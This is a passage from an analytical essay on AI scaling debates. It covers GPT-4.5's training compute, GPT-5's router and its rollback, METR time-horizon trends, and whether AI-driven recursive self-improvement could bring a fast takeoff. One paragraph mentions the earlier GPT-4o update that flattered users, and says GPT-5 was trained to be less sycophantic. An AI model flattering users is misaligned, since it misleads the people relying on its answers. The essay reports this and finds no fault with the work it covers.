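where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D the number of training tokens. Going from 200 billion active parameters to 600 billion is a threefold increase, and with twice the data it gives six times the compute. To reach ten times, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 1 trillion active parameters. The slip probably comes from GPT-4's total. If that was 1.8 trillion, a figure Kahn attributes to outside experts, then 600 billion is about right for a model with the same proportion active, but the total has grown only about threefold.

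Outside evidence supports the tenfold figure better than the 600 billion. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood published excerpts from a rough transcript of a discussion among GPT-4.5's builders. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, describes "aiming for another 10x jump". The team also explains that each whole GPT number stands for a hundredfold increase, so half a number would be tenfold. Chow and Whitaker, in tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, also use ten times. They estimate GPT-4's compute from reports of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens:

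6 × (2.8 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^25 operations

They get the same answer from reports that the hardware was 25,000 A100 chips running for three months at a third of their top speed. That would put GPT-4.5 at roughly 2 × 10^26 floating-point operations.

Lambert later raised his own figure, writing in Interconnects' *Some ideas for what comes next (Jun. 2025)* (2025) that GPT-4.5 had used "about 100x the compute of GPT-4" and was only slightly better on normal user metrics. The compute figure is almost certainly too high. Josh You, a data analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that even a run of 10^27 operations, half of what Lambert's figure implies, would take at least 200,000 chips. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and it needed many of them to serve users.

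Lambert may have been thinking of effective compute. OpenAI had written in the deleted passage that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than ten times, and using ten times the compute ten times as efficiently gives a hundred times the effective compute. But Lambert wrote about what the model cost to train, and his mistake makes scaling look much less worthwhile than it was.

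### Had scaling hit a wall?

Before GPT-4.5 was released, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's faith in scale, concluded that it had fallen short of what the scaling laws implied. Altman had announced in February 2025 that Orion would be called GPT-4.5, and Marcus reasoned in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* that OpenAI would otherwise have named it GPT-5. He also declared that the "myth" that data and parameter counts predict a system's performance was dead. After the launch, he called the model "a nothing burger".

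He was probably right about OpenAI's hopes. Two former employees told Kahn that the company had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5. The name GPT-4.5 is weaker evidence, because OpenAI's convention gives that name to a model trained with ten times GPT-4's compute.

Chow and Whitaker tested the claim about prediction more directly. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because the releases were so close together, Chow and Whitaker assumed that training methods had barely changed and that differences in benchmark scores came mostly from compute. They fitted a trend to the scores and extended it to GPT-4.5's estimated compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the trend. They thought it disappointed people because OpenAI had released so many better models since GPT-4, which hid how much pretraining alone had improved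 results.

This is good evidence against a sudden wall, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining as well as it seems to, because GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training than the Llama models. That could have lifted it onto a trend it would otherwise have missed. The result also doesn't refute Marcus's broader point that scaling "is not now and never was the whole answer". Lambert is unlikely to dispute that point, since he wrote in November that AGI would be a system with GPT-5 as only one part.

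OpenAI's training team was still convinced that lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways that are hard to pin down. They attributed GPT-4.5's common sense and feel for nuance to a small improvement in loss. Up to GPT-4, they had been limited mostly by compute, but with GPT-4.5 they were "much more data bound" for some kinds of data. They expected to make progress through successive data efficiency gains of 10% or 20%. Lockwood called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws", though a model can follow a scaling law and still be a poor product.

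### Why GPT-5 was a step down in compute

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 was probably the first whole-numbered GPT model to take less training compute than its immediate predecessor. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. The estimate covers only the final training run, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop once experiments are included.

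The argument depends on whether an extra dollar improved a model more in pretraining or in post-training. Until late 2024, labs typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Reasoning methods then made post-training so much more productive that labs could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a lab that had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

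OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks it didn't because this would have taken too long. Large models are slow and expensive to experiment on, suitable training tasks were scarce, and Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much that mattered.

On this account, larger pretraining runs still improved models, but for a while post-training gave much larger gains for the same compute. Epoch AI expected this advantage to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. It forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also points out that when a large model writes training data for a small one, it isn't obvious which model's total should include that compute.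 If Lambert is right that OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to train other models, some of the money spent on it benefited products with different names.

### Two forecasts that pull apart

In February 2025 Lambert predicted that "in as soon as a year" most of the models people worked with would be as large as GPT-4.5 and fast. In June he wrote that "scaling as a product differentiator died in 2024", suggesting that users were losing interest in size. He still expected models of GPT-4.5's size to become widely available, but thought anything larger might come only "every few years" or never.

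The first prediction doesn't seem to have come true on time. Seven months in, Epoch AI found that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Closed labs don't publish the sizes of their models, but makers of open models do, and even late in 2026 their flagships were smaller than Lambert's estimate of 5 to 7 trillion parameters. Lambert (2026) writes in *Interconnects* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, has three trillion parameters, and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model in some time, has about one trillion.

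For closed models, price is the main clue, and a poor one, since it also reflects hardware and profit margins.

| Model | Release | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (8,000-token context) | March 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 | $30 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 |
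| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |

Lambert had expected GPT-4.5's price to fall as GPT-4's did. He gave GPT-4o's launch price as $2.50 and $10, but OpenAI charged that only after a cut in August 2024. The comparison is weak mainly because GPT-4o was probably a much smaller model than GPT-4. The rumours he cited put GPT-4 at about 200 billion active parameters and GPT-4o at as few as 60 billion. So the price history shows that OpenAI could replace a big model with a cheaper one, but it is weak evidence of how cheap a big model can get.

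A higher price doesn't necessarily mean a larger model. GPT-5.5 costs twice as much as GPT-5.4, according to the price-comparison site Token Plan, but responds just as quickly, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). OpenAI could be running a larger model on better hardware, or charging more for a model of similar size.

Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026 and at first withheld from the public, cast doubt on the June forecast. In May Interconnects (2026) called it "a bellwether of the massive acceleration in training and research compute" at the largest American companies. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5, which it says has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, at twice the price of its Opus models. Lambert had given Opus as an example of the largest size class in June 2025, so a more expensive class had appeared above it within a year.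 Spokes Wiki's *Claude Fable 5* records that Willison judged the model to be "substantially larger", though Anthropic hasn't given its size.

In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert called Claude Fable 5 the smartest model available to the public and wrote that there were "no immediate walls in training LLMs". He saw no single breakthrough behind it and repeated the common view that Anthropic had improved every stage of training. He also quoted his June 2025 post, in which he had expected releases with minor benchmark gains, and conceded that "a few pieces of the progress dynamics have changed".

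The GPT-6 series is less clear evidence that size helps. OpenAI charges five times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-6 Sol, so it evidently believes some customers will pay for a top tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits bold decisions in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed Astra's compute, so outsiders can't check Epoch AI's forecast. At launch, Astra only matched the cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, according to figures Willison quoted, and did slightly better on a separate index for coding agents.

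Lambert's habits suggest "died" was too strong. In October 2026 he said he still used Fable for "very blurry things", such as checking his slides, because it understood him a bit better. For well-defined coding tasks, he thought a smaller model could be nearly as good and much faster. He criticised Kimi K3.1 Pro because he thought a model that large and slow should be good at working through a vague problem on its own.

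## What did GPT-5's router and its reception show?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The company probably used less compute to train it than it had for GPT-4.5, and put more effort into deciding how much computation each question needs. Lambert liked the model better than many commentators did. In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* (2025), he called it a good, cheap product and used it to forecast how fast AI would advance over the next 6 to 18 months.

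### How the router worked

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users had to pick from a list of models that Sam Altman called a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). GPT-5 replaced most of the list with two models. OpenAI's system card presents the fast one, gpt-5-main, as the successor to GPT-4o, and the other, gpt-5-thinking, as the successor to the reasoning model o3.

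The router chooses between them for each query based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training it on when users switch models, which answers they prefer, and how often the answers are correct. If people often switch to the reasoning model after a certain kind of question, for example, the router can learn to send such questions directly to that model. Once a user reaches the usage limit, a smaller version of each model takes over. OpenAI said it planned to merge all this into a single model "in the near future".

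OpenAI hasn't published the rule the router learned, but any such rule has to make roughly this trade-off:

use the reasoning model if V × G > C + W

G is how much better the answer would be with reasoning, V is what that improvement is worth, C is the extra computing cost, and W is the penalty for making the user wait. Reasoning barely improves the answer to "Why is the sky blue?", so G is close to zero and the fast model should answer it.

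Lambert called GPT-5 a system because more than one model writes its answers. Leading chat products already had extra components such as safety checkers, but he thought this was the first to use different weights for the main answer to similar queries. William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, told Goldman that the idea of combining models dates from around 2018 and that GPT-4 could have used routing without outsiders knowing. The writer of the newsletter Latent Space asked two OpenAI employees whether GPT-5 was a router and got inconclusive answers until the system card came out.

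GPT-5's accuracy could depend on which model the router chose. On SimpleQA without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of questions correctly and gpt-5-main answered 46%.

### Who should choose?

Lambert had argued for something like the router five months earlier, in Interconnects' *Where inference-time scaling pushes the market for AI companies* (2025). He had once been excited about letting users set the amount of computation. But setting it well takes a deep understanding of AI, and he decided that most consumers "will never know how to select the right model". He argued that the model should make the choice itself, based on its own limits.

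Yet when the router arrived, he planned to avoid it by defaulting to GPT-5 Thinking, sometimes moving up to the more expensive Pro mode, and using the standard model only for easy questions. The thinking mode had a button for getting an early answer, so he saw no reason to start with another mode. This fits his March post, which made an exception for power users like most of his readers.

But his argument points to a weakness in how the router learns. Two of its three kinds of feedback come from users' choices, and many of those users are the people he thought couldn't choose well. The third, correctness, is a better guide, but OpenAI can measure it reliably only when an answer can be checked.

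### The advertising theory

In *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) of SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on chips and AI, argued that GPT-5 disappointed power users because it was for the more than 700 million people who used ChatGPT for free, over 99% of whom had never used a reasoning model. They thought the router would let OpenAI make money from these free users.

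Doug and colleagues argued that a search engine spends about the same on every query, while a reasoning model can spend more to get a better answer. If the router also estimated a query's commercial value, OpenAI could answer the sky question for almost nothing and spend $50 of computation on "What is the best DUI lawyer near me" (DUI means drink-driving). ChatGPT could research local lawyers, contact several and collect a fee from the one the user hired. In the formula above, V would then include what a business would pay for the customer. They thought such fees were more likely than display ads. They noted that OpenAI had hired Fidji Simo, who had helped Facebook make money from mobile users, and that Altman had softened his dislike of advertising.

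*Why are people excited about the GPT-5 router?*, a reply published by 12 Grams of Carbon, agrees that OpenAI has to earn money from free users but questions why it needs a router to do so. Language models had been able to classify queries for years, and ChatGPT had already been passing image requests to DALL-E. The reply calls the choice between having a small separate model route queries and having the main model do it through a tool call "a distinction without a difference".

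The reply is right about the technology, because a single model could identify a valuable question and use more compute to answer it, although Doug and colleagues wrote that their shopping assistant was "only possible because of routing". Lambert also expected advertising to make ChatGPT very profitable, but he thought this because the cost of an ordinary query would fall almost to zero, which didn't depend on a router.

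### The rollback

Within days of the router's launch, OpenAI had to fix faulty routing and raise usage limits. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose lab studies routing, suspected that the system sometimes sent parts of one query to different models and produced contradictions, though he couldn't confirm it.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free and low-cost Go plans to reasoning models, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they chose a reasoning model, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% in four months but had also hurt the number of daily users, who preferred speed to better answers.

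Making users wait hurt OpenAI more than it had expected. The rollback presumably saved money too, and the two motives are hard to separate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught users that slower answers are often better. The rollback left the choice of model to the people Lambert had said would never know how to make it. He may still be right about them, since people who can't tell when an answer is better have little reason to wait for it. The rollback weakens the advertising theory more, because OpenAI took the router away from the users it was supposed to make profitable.

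### "A solid step"

Lambert thought GPT-5 was solid progress along the existing trend, but far from a step change. It ranked first in every category on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and first on the Artificial Analysis index. He considered both measures coarse and open to gaming, though still correlated with real use. Ranking first also doesn't show the size of the lead, so his best evidence is METR's time horizon.

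METR gives models software tasks that it has also timed with human experts, or whose human times it has estimated. It then fits a curve to predict how often a model succeeds at tasks of a given length. The curve has roughly this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. A user in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong forum discussion, compared this with 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, the previous leader, and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. GPT-5's horizon for 80% success was 25 minutes. The two GPT-5 figures give a b of about 0.8, which implies that GPT-5 would finish about a quarter of tasks that take a person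 eight hours.

Lambert's description, "in line with trends", fits the figures. GPT-5's horizon was 1.5 times that of o3, which had come out less than four months earlier. At that rate, the horizon would double in about six and a half months, close to the trend of about seven months that METR (2026) reports for 2019 to 2025.

Price impressed him more.

| Model, August 2025 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
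|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $1.25 | $10 |
| o3 | $2 | $8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompts up to 200,000 tokens) | $1.25 | $10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $3 | $15 |

Lambert thought matching Google was a substantial achievement because Google has cheaper infrastructure. GPT-5 also cost less than Claude Sonnet and was far better at coding than earlier OpenAI models. At these prices, it was cheaper than o3 only when a job used more than about 2.7 input tokens for each output token, and a long chain of thought counts as output.

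### AGI or a product for everyone

Lambert wrote that GPT-5 "was set up to fail" because OpenAI had told two stories about it. Altman had raised money on the promise of AGI, while ChatGPT was one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. To satisfy both, GPT-5 would have had to be AGI and also cheap enough to be the world's most-used AI system. Lambert thought that business and technology had made the outcome inevitable, and that GPT-5 would mainly strengthen OpenAI's market position.

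Altman's own account fits this. *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes an interview in which he said that OpenAI could have made another giant model, but had so few chips that it would have disappointed the people who wanted to use the model. OpenAI optimised for the cost of answering queries instead.

But this only limits what a company can offer everyone at once, and the company can still build something stronger for fewer people. Lambert went further, writing that raw performance would be the main factor if AGI "was a real goal". Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that OpenAI is in effect several companies, one of which serves people who mostly want to pay nothing, and that profits from them don't make AGI less likely. OpenAI was already selling the slower Thinking and Pro versions, and by September 2026 it was charging five times GPT-5's output price for GPT-6 Astra.

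### The launch and the return of GPT-4o

Lambert called GPT-5's launch "a messy release". OpenAI had mislabelled many of its charts, and its live demonstrations had bugs. He still predicted that 99% of ChatGPT users would be "so happy about the upgrade".

OpenAI removed the older models from ordinary ChatGPT accounts as soon as those accounts got GPT-5, with what Willison called "no deprecation period at all". Some users had treated GPT-4o as a friend, therapist or romantic partner, and they protested. Altman soon promised to bring it back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it again, and OpenAI had promised "plenty of notice" if it ever withdrew the model.

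OpenAI probably removed some of what people missed on purpose. After the flattering update in April, it had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. In early tests, flattery was 69% less common than with the latest GPT-4o in responses to free users, and 75% less common in responses to paying users. The protest doesn't show that most people disliked the new model, and Mowshowitz reported that use of OpenAI's models rose considerably after the launch.

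GPT-4o's return lasted six months. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) reported in January that OpenAI would remove it from ChatGPT on 13 February, along with the original GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking.

### Plateau or bad comparison?

Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". He told the Financial Times that GPT-5 had been the central icon of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling, and that the attempt had failed. Falcon told Goldman that each earlier GPT had been a massive jump but that "four to five was not noticeably better". According to You, who went further, single models were reaching saturation, and limits on chip memory meant the next one couldn't be ten times bigger.

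Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch but thought people were drawing the wrong lesson. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released r1 in January 2025. He considered it a good model that people overrated because of its low reported cost, popular app and lucky timing. He called GPT-5 a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment" because similar forces made people underrate it. He argued that many had tried the fast version when they should have judged the reasoning one, and that they had assumed the name meant a huge increase in compute.

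They disagreed mainly about what to compare GPT-5 with. GPT-5 was a modest advance on o3, but much of the progress since GPT-4 had already come with o3. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Falcon's comparison leaves out the models in between, so it is poor evidence of a plateau.

Mowshowitz worried most about Washington, where people who barely used AI were already asking what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. Lambert also expected critics to seize on flat benchmark scores, and he accepted that companies might find it harder to raise money on promises of AGI.

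### No clear walls

Lambert took the complaints about GPT-5 to mean that benchmark capabilities would "proceed a bit more slowly" but not hit clear walls. He thought the industry had the tools to keep overcoming obstacles for the next 6 to 18 months, a period that ends in February 2027.

He was right that progress would not hit a wall, but much too cautious about its speed. METR updated its measurements in November 2026, and Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If it had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level, a model released in September 2026 would have had a horizon of a little over eight hours. The comparison is rough because METR found its older set of tasks unreliable above 16 hours and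 had to add longer ones. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is becoming harder to measure.

Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). As late as March, Lambert wrote that another big step for language models was "hard to imagine" and that it was unclear what they would master that year beyond coding and using a computer through typed commands.

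### Abilities and products

In the GPT-5 review, Lambert wrote, "Abilities will develop more slowly than products." He then added that each release was extending the "product overhang", because the industry was creating untapped value faster than it was capturing it. This is in tension with his first claim, since a growing overhang means that abilities are getting ahead of products.

The second statement has held up better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates of METR's horizon with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI had found and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. Some of the gap could also exist because companies have not yet organised their work around AI, which would be an overhang in Lambert's sense.

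METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Better products alone are unlikely to fix this weakness. Reinforcement learning is harder to use on such tasks because no automatic check can quickly distinguish good answers from bad ones.

### Was exponential takeoff "very strained"?

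Lambert wrote that GPT-5 made it much harder to argue for an "exponential takeoff in ability". His wording is confusing, because the METR trend that GPT-5 matched is already exponential. He seems to have meant recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

Suppose AI ability takes 12 months to double, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r is 1, ability doubles every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. Takeoff needs r to stay below 1. If r is 0.5, for example, the doublings take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into two years.

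In August 2025 the evidence mostly supported Lambert's view. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought there were reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by then. He estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days, but without any very large jump. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion took GPT-5's 25-minute horizon as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of accelerating progress whose curve reached four hours at 80% success by the end of 2025.

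By March 2026 Lambert expected a year or more of rapid progress. He still argued in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) that self-improvement is real but "doesn't lead to fast takeoff". METR's tests of judgment partly support him, since no model managed to design a useful evaluation, which is part of AI research. Naam adds that the horizon OpenAI measured in its own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

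The strongest evidence against him came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, including results for unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from increasing. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well that evidence supports these conclusions.

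This is consistent with the poor results on judgment, because agents can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the ideas. But it does mean AI is speeding up its own development more than many people expected. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

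Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that Lambert's phrase combines. He now thinks AI will automate AI research much sooner than he had expected, but he is only moderately more confident than before that progress would then keep accelerating. Better AI adds research labour, and researchers have already doubled their pace without running short of computing power for experiments, though they might run short later. Some of the recent speed-up also came from reinforcement learning making progress easier, which may not happen again. In the made-up example, r has been below 1 recently, and nobody knows whether it will stay there.

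Lambert calls himself a moderate on recursive self-improvement (RSI). In September, in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), he accepted that OpenAI and Anthropic had thousands of agents doing fairly productive work, but he thought San Francisco's AI culture amplified every fear and that the step from there to extinction "feels very religious". Days later, in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (2026), he wrote that he and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI both had "so much uncertainty" about where AI was heading. He returned to the limits of self-improvement and to predictions for 2027 in *Podcast #21* (2026), published on 2 December. His doubts about a fast takeoff remain defensible, but GPT-5 no longer does much to support them, because it was on trend in August 2025 and the trend has since become steeper.
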